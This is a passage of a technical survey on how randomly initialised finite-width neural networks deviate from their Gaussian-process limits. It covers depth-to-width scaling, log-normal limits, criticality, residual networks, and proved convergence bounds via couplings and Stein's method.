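The expansion in powers of $1/n$ holds at a fixed depth, and its coefficients grow with depth. In the ReLU network at one input, each hidden layer adds about $5/n$ to the variance of the conditional variance, so $L$ layers add about $5L/n$. Ten hidden layers of 1,000 units give an excess kurtosis of 0.15, the same as a single layer of 100 units. The small parameter is therefore the depth-to-width ratio $L/n$, so width alone does not determine how close a network is to its Gaussian limit.

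### Layers of different widths

When the widths differ, a sum replaces the ratio. The conditional variance of the ReLU network is a product $V_L=F_1F_2\cdots F_L$ of independent factors, one per layer. The factor $F_\ell$ is an average over $n_\ell$ units, with mean 1 and second moment $1+5/n_\ell$, so the excess kurtosis is

$$\kappa=3\Big[\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(1+\frac5{n_\ell}\Big)-1\Big].$$

Write $S=1/n_1+\dots+1/n_L$ for the sum of the inverse widths. Multiplying out the product gives at least $1+5S$, and each factor is at most $e^{5/n_\ell}$, so

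$$15\,S\;\le\;\kappa\;\le\;3\,(e^{5S}-1).$$

Both sides are close to $15S$ when $S$ is small. To first order, then, the widths matter only through $S$.

| Hidden widths | $S$ | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | 0.060 | 0.99 |
| 50, 100, 150 | 0.037 | 0.58 |
| 150, 100, 50 | 0.037 | 0.58 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 0.030 | 0.47 |
| 50, 100, 15,000 | 0.030 | 0.47 |
| 100, 100, 150 | 0.027 | 0.42 |

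The narrowest layers have the most effect on how close a network is to its Gaussian limit. In a network with hidden layers of 50, 100 and 150 units, adding 50 units to the narrowest layer lowers the kurtosis more than adding 14,850 units to the widest. For a fixed total number of units, the kurtosis is lowest when all the layers have the same width. A network with unequal layers behaves roughly like one whose layers all have the harmonic mean of its widths, which is 82 in this example, compared with an ordinary average of 100.

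The order of the layers makes no difference here because the factors of a product commute. The order matters when later layers damp the variation from earlier ones, as in the example above with $C_W=0.8$.

### How fast the widths must grow

The 2018 theorems keep the depth fixed while the widths go to infinity. The two inequalities for $\kappa$ also cover the ReLU network when its depth grows with the widths. If $S$ tends to 0, so does the variance of $V_L$, and the output tends to a Gaussian. Otherwise the kurtosis does not tend to 0. With equal widths, the condition for a Gaussian limit is that $L/n$ tends to 0.

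A network can be arbitrarily deep and still be close to Gaussian if its later layers widen quickly enough. Suppose layer $\ell$ has $100\,\ell^2$ units. The sum of the inverse squares converges, so $S$ stays below 0.0165 and the kurtosis below 0.26 at every depth. With $100\,\ell$ units in layer $\ell$, $S$ grows like the logarithm of the depth, and the kurtosis is 0.88 after 100 layers. With 100 units in every layer, the kurtosis is about 390 after 100 layers.

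Much less has been proved for general activations. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) establishes a Gaussian limit for every Lipschitz activation, even with non-Gaussian weights, when $L$ grows no faster than a multiple of $(\log_2 n)^{1/3}$. If that multiple is 1, ten layers require $2^{1000}$ units per layer. Celli notes that the condition is far from sharp in special cases, such as the ReLU with Gaussian weights at one input.

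### A product of many random factors

If $L/n$ tends to a positive constant, the conditional variance does not settle at any value. Its logarithm is a sum over the layers,

$$\log V_L=\log F_1+\log F_2+\dots+\log F_L .$$

Each $F_\ell$ differs from 1 by a small random amount with variance $5/n_\ell$. Expanding the logarithm to second order shows that $\log F_\ell$ has mean about $-5/(2n_\ell)$ and variance about $5/n_\ell$. These logarithms are small, numerous and independent, so by the central limit theorem their sum is approximately Gaussian, with mean $-\beta/2$ and variance $\beta=5S$. A variable whose logarithm is Gaussian is called log-normal. The central limit theorem therefore applies both to the sum over units, which makes the output Gaussian once the earlier layers are fixed, and to the sum over layers, which makes the logarithm of the output's variance Gaussian.

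*Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) proves this for weights with any symmetric distribution that has finite moments of every order and gives no single value positive probability. The weight distribution affects $\beta$ only through its fourth moment, which enters through the first layer and has an effect of order $1/n_1$. The Kolmogorov distance between $\log V_L$ and its Gaussian limit is at most a constant times $(\sum_\ell 1/n_\ell^2)^{1/5}$, which for a fixed ratio $L/n$ shrinks only like $n^{-1/5}$. The theorem also covers the gradient of the network with respect to its input, which was their main interest. When $L/n$ is large, gradients at the start of training are practically zero for some draws of the weights and very large for others.

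The output is $\sqrt{V_L}\,g$, a Gaussian multiplied by an independent log-normal factor. The table gives the output's properties in the limit of large $n$ and $L$.

| $L/n$ | $\beta$ | Median of $V_L$ | Networks with $V_L$ above its mean of 1 | Excess kurtosis $3(e^\beta-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 46% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 36% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 21% | 34 |
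| 1 | 5 | 0.08 | 13% | 442 |

At a ratio of 1, a typical network has an output variance of about a twelfth of the average, because rare networks with huge outputs raise the average. Four in a million networks have $V_L$ above about 1,800, and they contribute half of the fourth moment. A simulation of a few thousand networks would almost certainly miss them and give a kurtosis estimate far below 442. In this regime the kurtosis describes what one sees in practice poorly, and the median of $V_L$ describes it better.

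*Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) shows that the moments of the output converge to those of a Gaussian variable times a log-normal one when depth grows in proportion to width. But other distributions have the same moments as a log-normal, so convergence of the moments does not imply convergence of the distribution. Hanin and Nica prove convergence of the moments and of the distribution separately.

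The limit also depends on the order in which depth and width grow. If the width goes to infinity first, every factor becomes 1, and so does $V_L$. If the depth goes to infinity at a fixed width, $\log V_L$ divided by $L$ tends to the average of $\log F$, which is negative. $V_L$ therefore tends to 0 in almost every network, although its mean is 1 at every depth. In a ReLU network, $V_L$ can also become exactly 0, because all $n$ units in a layer output 0 with probability $2^{-n}$, and everything after that layer is then 0. At width 10 this happens about once in a thousand layers.

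### Where the first-order correction falls short

The first-order value of the ReLU kurtosis falls further below the exact value as depth grows, because the exact formula contains $(1+5/n)^L \approx e^{5L/n}$ and the recursion keeps only the linear term of this exponential. Hanin explains that terms of order $1/n^k$ often grow like $L^k$. When $L/n$ is of order one, every order of the expansion therefore contributes about equally, and adding a few more terms does not make it accurate.

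Linear networks allow an exact check with several inputs. Take $\sigma(t)=t$, no biases and $C_W=1$, and write $K_{ij}$ for the limit kernel at inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, which is the same at every layer. Nica and Ortmann found that

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big[V_L(x_1,x_2),V_L(x_3,x_4)\big]=a_L\,(K_{13}K_{24}+K_{14}K_{23})+b_L\,K_{12}K_{34},$$

$$a_L=\tfrac13\Big[\big(1+\tfrac2n\big)^L-\big(1-\tfrac1n\big)^L\Big],\qquad b_L=\tfrac13\Big[\big(1+\tfrac2n\big)^L+2\big(1-\tfrac1n\big)^L-3\Big].$$

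To first order, $a_L=L/n$ and $b_L=0$, so the $b_L$ term drops out of the recursion. For orthogonal inputs of unit length, that term is the covariance between $V_L(x,x)$ and $V_L(x',x')$.

This covariance arises in two steps. A random matrix of finite width does not keep orthogonal vectors orthogonal, so after one layer the images of $x$ and $x'$ overlap slightly, by a random amount with variance $1/n$. Because of this overlap, the random amounts by which the next matrix stretches or shrinks the two images are correlated. Each layer increases the covariance by $2/n$ times the variance of the overlap. That variance grows like $\ell/n$ with the layer number $\ell$, so over all $L$ layers the increases add up to about $(L/n)^2$.

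Nica and Ortmann compared these predictions with simulated linear networks of width 32 and ReLU networks of width 64, up to depth 32. The table gives the covariance between the squares of two different output units, which equals the covariance of the conditional variances.

| Network | Inputs | $L$ | First order | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $n=32$ | Same | 8 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Linear, $n=32$ | Same | 32 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
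| Linear, $n=32$ | Orthogonal | 8 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Linear, $n=32$ | Orthogonal | 32 | 0 | 1.6 |
| ReLU, $n=64$ | Same | 8 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| ReLU, $n=64$ | Same | 32 | 2.5 | 10.1 |

For the ReLU with two different inputs there is no exact formula, so simulations serve as the reference. The recursion is again accurate at small $L/n$ and too low once $L/n$ is of order one. It correctly predicts a positive covariance for orthogonal inputs, because ReLU layers make such inputs positively correlated even at infinite width.

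### Tuning to criticality

The accumulation of $5/n$ per layer depends on the choice $C_W=1$, $C_b=0$, for which a ReLU layer neither damps nor amplifies an error in the variance. Choosing $C_W$ and $C_b$ in this way is called tuning to criticality. Hanin states it as three conditions on the limit kernel. Let $F(v)$ be the variance that leaves a layer at infinite width when the variance $v$ enters it. There must be a variance $K_*$ with $F(K_*)=K_*$. A small change in the variance must pass through unchanged, so $F'(K_*)=1$. And a small difference between two inputs must pass through unchanged, which requires

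$$\chi_\perp=C_W\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(z)^2\big]=1,$$

where $z$ is Gaussian with variance $K_*$. If $\chi_\perp$ is below 1, nearby inputs become more alike with every layer, and researchers call the network ordered. If it is above 1, they call it chaotic.

The ReLU network with $C_W=0.8$ and $C_b=0.2$ is ordered. Its kurtosis levels off as the depth grows, so $L/n$ is no longer the relevant quantity. But each layer also multiplies the difference between nearby inputs, measured in the kernel, by 0.8, so about a hundred-thousandth of it remains after fifty layers. At criticality the difference shrinks only like $1/L^2$. Hanin reports that deep fully connected networks without residual connections or normalisation are stable enough to train only near criticality, which is where non-Gaussianity accumulates with depth.

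For tanh, the critical choice is $C_W=1$ and $C_b=0$, and the fixed point is $K_*=0$. The variance falls slowly with depth because tanh flattens large values. For small $v$, $F(v)\approx v-2v^2$, so the variance at layer $\ell$ is about $1/(2\ell)$.

Hanin proved that to leading order in $1/n$ the fourth cumulant still grows like $L/n$ relative to the squared variance. The earlier recursion shows why. Let $r_\ell$ be the variance of the conditional variance divided by the square of its mean. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so each layer adds $2/n$, as in a linear network. The factor on the inherited variation is $F'(v)^2\approx1-4/\ell$, while the squared mean falls by a factor of about $1-2/\ell$. Together,

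$$r_{\ell+1}\approx\frac2n+\Big(1-\frac2\ell\Big)r_\ell .$$

Substituting $r_\ell=c\,\ell/n$ gives $c=2-2c$, so $c=2/3$, which is Hanin's constant. The excess kurtosis is three times $r_L$, or $2L/n$, compared with $6L/n$ for a linear network and $15L/n$ for the ReLU. At the same depth and width, the critical tanh network is therefore several times closer to Gaussian than the ReLU network. Its gradient varies more than its output, since the squared derivative of the output with respect to one input coordinate has a relative variation governed by $8/3$ times $L/n$, four times the constant for the output.

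The constant $2/3$ is the same for every smooth, odd, tanh-like activation that meets Hanin's conditions. But the theorem's error terms may depend on $L$ in an unspecified way, so the theorem does not determine what happens when $L$ and $n$ grow together. Hanin conjectures that in this limit, for every critical activation, the output at one input has a limiting distribution that depends only on the activation and the limit of $L/n$. For the ReLU, it is the distribution of a Gaussian variable times a log-normal variable.

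The ReLU case is also partly open when there are several inputs. Correlations between outputs tend to 1 with depth, so the limiting random function is constant on each sphere around the origin. Hanin suggests rescaling distances between inputs as the network grows to prevent this.

### Residual networks

Most deep networks in use have residual connections, which add the input of a layer to its output. Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, studied ReLU networks of the form

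$$z^{(\ell)}=\alpha\,z^{(\ell-1)}+\lambda\sqrt{\tfrac2n}\;W^{(\ell)}\max\big(0,z^{(\ell-1)}\big),$$

where the entries of $W^{(\ell)}$ are standard Gaussians. The constant $\alpha$ weights the skip connection and $\lambda$ the new layer. When depth and width grow in proportion, the output is again a Gaussian times a log-normal factor. Let $s=\lambda^2/(\alpha^2+\lambda^2)$ be the new layer's share of the variance. The part of $\beta$ that comes from separate layers is then

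$$\frac{2+L\,s\,(4+s)}{n}.$$

When $\alpha=0$, the share is 1 and each layer contributes $5/n$. When $\alpha=\lambda$, the share is one half and each layer contributes $2.25/n$.

On this count, skip connections would halve the non-Gaussianity, but they also correlate the layers. Each layer's vector points in nearly the same direction as the one before it. If the ReLU happens to let through more than half of the vector's squared length at one layer, it tends to do so again at the next, and the deviations reinforce each other. For $\alpha=\lambda$, Li and colleagues' formula for these correlations adds about $3.2/n$ per layer, bringing the total to about $5.4/n$. A residual network of this kind is slightly further from Gaussian than a plain one of the same size.

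The correlations also leave slightly fewer than half of the units active on average, which Li and colleagues call hypoactivation. The effect is of order $1/n$ per layer. Their theorem for ordinary residual networks rests on a conjecture about the size of these effects, and their simulations support the conjecture. They avoid it with a modified network, the Balanced ResNet, in which each unit uses either $\max(0,t)$ or $\max(0,-t)$, chosen at random and fixed. This removes the correlations and leaves only the contributions from separate layers. In simulations at width 100, the log-normal prediction matched both kinds of network closely, whereas the Gaussian limit was already visibly wrong at ten layers.

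The accumulation disappears if each layer's contribution shrinks as the network gets deeper. With $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=1/\sqrt L$, the formula gives $\beta\approx6/n$ for a Balanced ResNet of any depth. Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, proved that under this scaling the network's covariance converges to the same limit whether width or depth grows first or both grow together.

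*Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) extends the result to any fixed number of training steps, for linear activations and gradient descent with clipping, which caps the size of each update. The error is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt L$. Without clipping, the limits still agree in probability, but at any fixed width the mean square of the output diverges with depth after a single step, because rare networks have enormous outputs, as in the log-normal case.

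### Depth-to-width ratios in practice

Fully connected networks in theoretical work often have depth-to-width ratios of a few hundredths. The networks in the Alignment Research Center's contest have eight hidden layers of width 256, so $L/n=0.03$ and the excess kurtosis is 0.50. Among large language models, OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model has 48 layers of width 1,600, also a ratio of 0.03, and GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288, a ratio of 0.008. The ReLU formula would give excess kurtoses of 0.49 and 0.12, but these are unreliable estimates for transformers. A transformer layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block with a wider hidden layer, so even the number of layers depends on how one counts. Attention also causes a departure from Gaussian behavior that depends on the number of heads and does not shrink with width.

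Transformers also normalise the vectors inside the network, which interrupts the compounding. If a fully connected ReLU network rescales the inputs to each hidden layer so that their mean square is exactly 1, the conditional variance depends only on the last hidden layer, and the excess kurtosis at a single input is about $9/n$ at any depth. Depth still matters for several inputs, because rescaling a vector does not change its direction. The angle between two inputs therefore evolves exactly as it would without normalisation, and its fluctuations still build up with $L/n$.

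Width is ambiguous in a convolutional network because each unit takes input from a small patch of an image across multiple channels. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 13 convolutional layers with 64 to 512 channels. Its filters are three by three pixels, so each unit adds up nine times as many terms as there are channels. The sum of the inverse widths over these layers is 0.07 if width means the number of channels, and 0.008 if it means the number of terms.

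*Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the neural tangent kernel varies between random draws of the weights in convolutional tanh networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels. This kernel is the inner product of the output's parameter gradients at two inputs, and it becomes constant at infinite width. With $\chi_\perp=1$, the curves for different channel counts nearly coincided when the variation was plotted against the ratio of layers to channels. In the chaotic regime, the curves nearly coincided for fully connected networks but not for convolutional ones. In the ordered regime, the variation stayed small at every depth. The evidence is numerical and covers one family of architectures.

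Recurrent networks depart from their infinite-width limit much sooner than feedforward networks, because they apply the same matrix at every step and any direction it stretches is stretched again each time. In *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, Seleznova (2026) computed the average squared length of the state exactly for linear recurrent networks with complex Gaussian weights. This average stays at 1 at infinite width, but at finite width $n$ it remains close to 1 only while the number of steps $t$ is small compared with $\sqrt n$. When $t=c\sqrt n$ with $c$ fixed, it approaches $2\sinh(c^2/2)/c^2$ as $n$ grows. At a width of 1,024, the average is almost 10 after 96 steps, whereas it is still exactly 1 in a feedforward linear network of the same width with 96 independent matrices.

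## Proved bounds on the distance to the Gaussian limit

Exact formulas like those for ReLU and linear networks exist for very few activations. For the others, results about finite networks have to come from inequalities that hold at every width. The first such inequality for whole random functions appeared in 2021, and the first for networks with several hidden layers appeared in 2022. By late 2026 there were around a dozen. They differ in the outputs they compare with the limit, the distance they use, and their assumptions about the weights. The rates below are for a fixed depth and hidden layers of equal width $n$, and many of the theorems don't specify the constant in front.

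### One hidden layer, all inputs at once

Eldan, Mikulincer and Schramm (2021), in *Non-asymptotic approximations of neural networks by Gaussian processes*, studied networks with one hidden layer,

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n s_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

with random signs $s_j$ as outgoing weights, Gaussian incoming weights $w_j$, and inputs $x$ on the unit sphere in $n_0$ dimensions. They compared the whole random function with a Gaussian process by means of couplings. A coupling generates two random objects from a common source of randomness while each keeps its own distribution. The Wasserstein distance is the average gap under the best coupling, and for functions one has to choose what "gap" means. Eldan and colleagues used the largest gap over the sphere in some theorems and the root mean square gap in others.

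A polynomial activation makes the problem finite-dimensional. With $\sigma(t)=t^2$, for example,

$$f(x)=x^\top M x,\qquad M=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n s_j\,w_jw_j^\top .$$

At any width, $f$ is a quadratic function, and all its randomness is in the matrix $M$. Because $M$ is a sum of $n$ independent random matrices, a central limit theorem for vectors with a known rate bounds its distance from a Gaussian matrix. A close coupling of the matrices then gives a close coupling of the functions. For a polynomial of degree $d$, the largest gap between the functions is on average at most a constant times $(n_0^{5d-1/2}/n)^{1/6}$. For the single power $t^d$, Eldan and colleagues improve this to $(n_0^{2.5d-1.5}/n)^{1/2}$.

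The bound grows quickly with the input dimension $n_0$. For $t^2$, the factor $n_0^{3.5}$ can be lowered to $n_0^3$ but no further, because earlier work on random matrices shows that $M$ is far from every Gaussian matrix when $n$ is much smaller than $n_0^3$. With 100 input coordinates, the network needs well over a million hidden units before the whole function is close to Gaussian, although 200 units are enough to bring the excess kurtosis at a single input below 0.05.

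For other activations, Eldan and colleagues approximate $\sigma$ by polynomials of increasing degree and apply the polynomial result, whose constant grows very quickly with the degree. The kink in the ReLU makes these approximations converge slowly, so the bound on the root mean square gap is of order $\log n_0\,\log\log n/\log n$. Halving this bound requires roughly squaring the width. For tanh, which is smooth, the bound falls faster than any power of $1/\log n$ but more slowly than any power of $1/n$.

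They point out that the ReLU and polynomial cases may really differ. A wide ReLU network can come close to any continuous function on the sphere, so the random functions it produces range over an infinite-dimensional space, while those of a polynomial network stay in a fixed finite-dimensional one. But later theorems gave much faster rates for ReLU networks, so much of the slowness came from the earlier proof method.

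### Coupling the layers of a deep network

*Quantitative Gaussian Approximation of Randomly Initialized Deep Neural Networks* (Basteri and Trevisan, 2022) gave the first convergence rate for networks with several hidden layers. It assumes Gaussian weights and biases and a Lipschitz activation, and bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance between the network's outputs at any fixed finite set of inputs and their Gaussian limit.

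The proof proceeds layer by layer. Let $z^{(\ell)}$ contain the inputs to all $n_\ell$ units of layer $\ell$, and let $G^{(\ell)}$ contain $n_\ell$ independent copies of the limiting Gaussian vector. Let $D_\ell$ be the 2-Wasserstein distance between $z^{(\ell)}$ and $G^{(\ell)}$ divided by $\sqrt{n_\ell}$, which is the root mean square gap per unit. At the first hidden layer, $D_1=0$ because $z^{(1)}$ is exactly Gaussian.

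To get from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell+1$, Basteri and Trevisan introduce an intermediate layer that applies the actual weight matrix to the limiting variables $G^{(\ell)}$ instead of $z^{(\ell)}$. By the triangle inequality, $D_{\ell+1}$ is at most the distance between the actual and intermediate layers plus the distance between the intermediate layer and the limit.

The real layer and the intermediate layer apply the same weights to slightly different inputs. If we couple $z^{(\ell)}$ and $G^{(\ell)}$ as closely as possible, the activation multiplies their differences by at most its largest slope, $\mathrm{Lip}(\sigma)$, and the weights multiply the mean squared difference per unit by $C_W$. The gap between the two layers is therefore at most $\sqrt{C_W}\,\mathrm{Lip}(\sigma)\,D_\ell$.

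The intermediate layer and the limit are both Gaussian once we fix $G^{(\ell)}$. Their biases can be the same and drop out. Without them, the intermediate layer has the random covariance matrix

$$V=\frac{C_W}{n_\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{n_\ell}\sigma\big(G^{(\ell)}_j\big)\,\sigma\big(G^{(\ell)}_j\big)^\top,$$

and the limit has its mean, $K=\mathbb E[V]$. The terms of the sum are exactly independent, so $V-K$ is of order $1/\sqrt{n_\ell}$. To couple Gaussian vectors with covariances $V$ and $K$, take one standard Gaussian vector $g$ and use $\sqrt V\,g$ and $\sqrt K\,g$. The root mean square gap is then the size of the difference between the two matrix square roots, and

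$$\big\|\sqrt V-\sqrt K\big\|\le\frac{\|V-K\|}{\sqrt{\lambda}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$. (If $K$ is singular, $V$ vanishes in the same directions, and the smallest positive eigenvalue takes the place of $\lambda$.) Adding the two gaps gives

$$D_{\ell+1}\le\sqrt{C_W}\,\mathrm{Lip}(\sigma)\,D_\ell+\frac{c_\ell}{\sqrt{n_\ell}},$$

with constants $c_\ell$ that one can compute from the activation and the limit kernel. Starting from $D_1=0$, the output's distance from its limit is at most a constant times $\sum_\ell 1/\sqrt{n_\ell}$, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$ at equal widths.

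For the ReLU network with $C_W=1$, the recursion multiplies earlier errors by $\sqrt2$ at every layer, although by the exact formula they roughly add. The bound's order in $n$ is also too pessimistic. With one hidden layer, one input and conditional variance $V$, the coupling of $\sqrt V\,g$ with $g$ has a root mean square gap of about $\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(V)}/2=1.12/\sqrt n$, or 0.11 at width 100. But by the Edgeworth correction, the best coupling of the output with a Gaussian has a gap of about $1.53/n$, or 0.015 at width 100. The proof matches each draw of the hidden layer separately to a Gaussian of variance 1, so draws with too much or too little variance both count as errors, although they largely cancel in the mixture.

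### Stein's method

Stein's method, which the statistician Charles Stein introduced in the early 1970s, can exploit this cancellation. It rests on an identity that holds for a standard Gaussian $Z$ and for no other distribution: for every smooth function $f$ that does not grow too fast,

$$\mathbb E[Z f(Z)]=\mathbb E[f'(Z)].$$

Let $F$ be the output of a random network with Gaussian weights at one input, and let $A$ be its conditional variance, scaled so that $\mathbb E[A]=1$. Given $A$, the output is Gaussian with variance $A$, so $\mathbb E[F f(F)]=\mathbb E[A f'(F)]$. A standard Gaussian satisfies $\mathbb E[F f(F)]=\mathbb E[f'(F)]$, so how far $F$ is from satisfying this identity depends on how far $A$ is from 1.

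To turn this into a distance, take a test function $g$ with values between 0 and 1, such as one that equals 1 on some event and 0 elsewhere. Solve Stein's equation,

$$f'(x)-x f(x)=g(x)-\mathbb E[g(Z)],$$

for $f$. Putting $x=F$ and averaging gives

$$\mathbb E[g(F)]-\mathbb E[g(Z)]=\mathbb E\big[(1-A)\,f'(F)\big].$$

The right-hand side no longer contains $Z$. The solution satisfies $|f'|\le2$, so the difference is at most $2\,\mathbb E|1-A|$, which is at most $2\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(A)}$. Since $\operatorname{Var}(A)$ is of order $1/n$, the total variation distance is at most of order $n^{-1/2}$. In *Normal Approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks*, Apollonio, De Canditiis and colleagues prove bounds of this order for deep networks, including networks with step-function activations, which Basteri and Trevisan's theorem does not cover.

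Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, apply Stein's equation a second time. The right-hand side above has the form $2\,\mathbb E[(1-A)h(F)]$ with $|h|\le1$. Because $1-A$ has mean zero, subtracting the constant $\mathbb E[h(Z)]$ from $h(F)$ changes nothing. Now solve Stein's equation for $h$ in place of $g$, and call the solution $k$, which satisfies $|k'|\le4$. Then

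$$\mathbb E[(1-A)h(F)]=\mathbb E\big[(1-A)\big(k'(F)-Fk(F)\big)\big]=\mathbb E\big[(1-A)^2\,k'(F)\big]\le4\operatorname{Var}(A).$$

The middle step uses the conditional Gaussian identity again to replace $Fk(F)$ with $A k'(F)$. The total variation distance is therefore at most $8\operatorname{Var}(A)$. A similar argument bounds the Wasserstein distance by $4\operatorname{Var}(A)$. The factor 8 is larger than necessary, since the true total variation distance is about $0.175\operatorname{Var}(A)$ in a wide network, but the bound now depends on the variance instead of its square root.

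### The exact order at one input

The rest of the proof bounds $\operatorname{Var}(V_L)$. For a deep network, Hanin's cumulant estimates show that this variance and the difference between the mean of $V_L$ and the limit kernel are both at most a constant times $1/n$. Changing a Gaussian's variance by that amount moves the distribution by order $1/n$ in total variation.

Favaro and colleagues prove a bound for random networks with Gaussian weights, fixed depth and an activation whose derivative grows at most polynomially, such as the ReLU or tanh. If the limiting variance at a given input is positive, the total variation and Wasserstein distances between one output at that input and its Gaussian limit are at most $C/n$, where $C$ depends on the depth, the activation, the variances and the size of the input. The same bound holds for derivatives of the output with respect to the input, under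 a similar condition on their limiting variance.

They also prove that no faster rate is possible. The average of $\cos(F)$ is $\mathbb E[e^{-A/2}]$, while for a Gaussian with the same variance it is $e^{-1/2}$. Expanding the exponential around $A=1$ gives

$$\mathbb E[\cos F]-\mathbb E[\cos Z]=e^{-1/2}\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(A)}{8}+O(n^{-2}).$$

The cosine and its slope are both at most 1 in absolute value, so this difference is a lower bound on both the Wasserstein distance and twice the total variation distance. For one ReLU layer, this gives a lower bound of about $0.38/n$ on the Wasserstein distance, whose actual value is about $0.94/n$.

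The lower bound requires that the conditional variance not be constant. A network with the sign activation has an exactly Gaussian output at a single input, but the theorem does not cover this activation because it is discontinuous. Among continuous activations, only constant ones give a constant conditional variance.

### Why the rate is not the classical one

The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error of the Gaussian approximation to a sum of $n$ terms by a multiple of $1/\sqrt n$. Trevisan (2023), in *Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights*, calls the rate $1/n$ better than the central limit theorem would naively suggest. As with one hidden layer, the rate improves because the third cumulant, which causes the error of order $n^{-1/2}$, is zero for symmetric distributions, so the fourth cumulant gives the leading error, as Nica and Ortmann note.

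The output of a network with Gaussian weights is symmetric about zero at every depth, because reversing the signs of the last layer's weights and bias reverses the sign of the output, and the reversed weights are exactly as likely as the original ones. Symmetry alone does not guarantee a rate faster than $1/\sqrt n$. The total of $n$ fair coin tosses is symmetric about its mean, but its Kolmogorov distance to the Gaussian shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$ because the possible totals lie on a grid. A network's output does not lie on a grid, since Gaussian weights spread it smoothly.

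Skewed weights bring back the classical rate. Suppose that the outgoing weights of a ReLU layer are proportional to $E-1$, where $E$ has the exponential distribution with mean 1. They have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 2 before scaling. The skewness of the output is then

$$\frac{2\,\mathbb E[\sigma(z)^3]}{\sqrt n}=\frac{4.51}{\sqrt n},$$

and the Kolmogorov distance is about $0.30/\sqrt n$. At width 1,000 this is 0.0095, compared with 0.00034 for Gaussian weights.

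### Several inputs and the rank of the covariance

For several inputs, Favaro and colleagues prove a bound of order $n^{-1/2}$ on the convex distance, provided that the limiting covariance matrix of the chosen inputs is invertible at every layer. The convex distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same convex set, and it lies between the Kolmogorov and total variation distances.

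Their second application of Stein's equation does not carry over to several variables, because the equation then involves the second derivatives of the unknown function, which may be unbounded when the test function is merely bounded. Favaro and colleagues conjectured that the true order is still $1/n$ but thought a proof of this kind was beyond current techniques.

Other methods also gave bounds of order $1/n$. About five months later, Trevisan posted a proof that the 2-Wasserstein distance at any finite set of inputs is of order $1/n$ for Lipschitz activations, again assuming invertible limiting covariances. Favaro and colleagues note that their lower bound at one input shows that this order cannot be improved. Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, proved a bound of the same order in total variation, which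 implies the conjecture for the convex distance. Their theorem covers activations with polynomial growth.

Celli and Peccati work with relative entropy, the average of $\log(p/\varphi)$ under $p$, where $p$ is the density of the output and $\varphi$ that of the Gaussian. The corrected density at one input shows why this works. There $p/\varphi$ is about $1+\frac{\kappa}{24}H_4$, where $\kappa$ is the excess kurtosis and $H_4$ the fourth Hermite polynomial. The relative entropy is quadratic in the correction and is about $\kappa^2/48$, so it is of order $1/n^2$. Two standard inequalities bound the total variation distance by the square root of half the entropy, which is $0.10\,\kappa$, and the 2-Wasserstein distance by the square root of twice the entropy, which is $0.20\,\kappa$. Both bounds are of order $1/n$. The true values are $0.058\,\kappa$ for total variation and $0.10\,\kappa$ for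 2-Wasserstein.

The condition on the covariance matrix matters because standard deviations are sensitive to changes in small variances. If a variance increases by 0.05, the standard deviation increases by 0.025 when the variance starts at 1, but by 0.145 when it starts at 0.01. For matrices, this sensitivity appears as the factor $1/\sqrt\lambda$ in Basteri and Trevisan's inequality, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue. The convex distance bound of Favaro and colleagues contains the factor $\lambda^{-3/2}$.

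When two inputs are at a small angle, their output covariance has a small eigenvalue, since their outputs are almost the same. In a ReLU network without biases, the covariance for the inputs $x$ and $2x$ is singular, because the output at $2x$ is always twice that at $x$. The smaller eigenvalue also shrinks with depth. For two unit inputs at a right angle, it is 0.68 with one hidden layer, 0.51 with two and 0.40 with three, and it tends to zero like $1/L^2$ as the depth $L$ grows. The constant in front of $1/n$ therefore grows with depth, both because this eigenvalue shrinks and because non-Gaussianity accumulates.

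If the limit is confined to a plane and the network's outputs are not, the convex and total variation distances are 1 at every width. For smooth activations, Favaro and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the network with a Gaussian that has the network's own covariance instead of the limit kernel, and their bound is still of order $n^{-1/2}$. Trevisan's theorem also gives only $n^{-1/2}$ when the covariance does not have full rank.

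The constants in these theorems grow with the number of inputs. In the convex distance bound, the constant is at most proportional to the 65/24 power of the number of outputs compared. Favaro and colleagues call the exponent an artefact of their proof.

### Whole functions at any depth

Favaro and colleagues also extend the coupling argument to whole functions on a ball. The covariance becomes an operator with infinitely many eigenvalues, which tend to zero, so the inequality with $1/\sqrt\lambda$ is useless. They use instead a variant of an inequality of Powers and Størmer, which needs no smallest eigenvalue. For operators $S_1$ and $S_2$, it bounds $\|\sqrt{S_1}-\sqrt{S_2}\|$ by

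$$\big|\operatorname{Tr}S_1-\operatorname{Tr}S_2\big|^{1/2}+\sqrt2\,\|S_1-S_2\|^{1/4}\,\big(\operatorname{Tr}\sqrt{S_1}\big)^{1/2}.$$

The random covariance differs from the limit kernel by order $n^{-1/2}$, and raising this to the power $1/4$ gives $n^{-1/8}$. The sum of the square roots of the limit kernel's eigenvalues must be finite, which holds for the ReLU on the sphere and for smooth activations on a ball.

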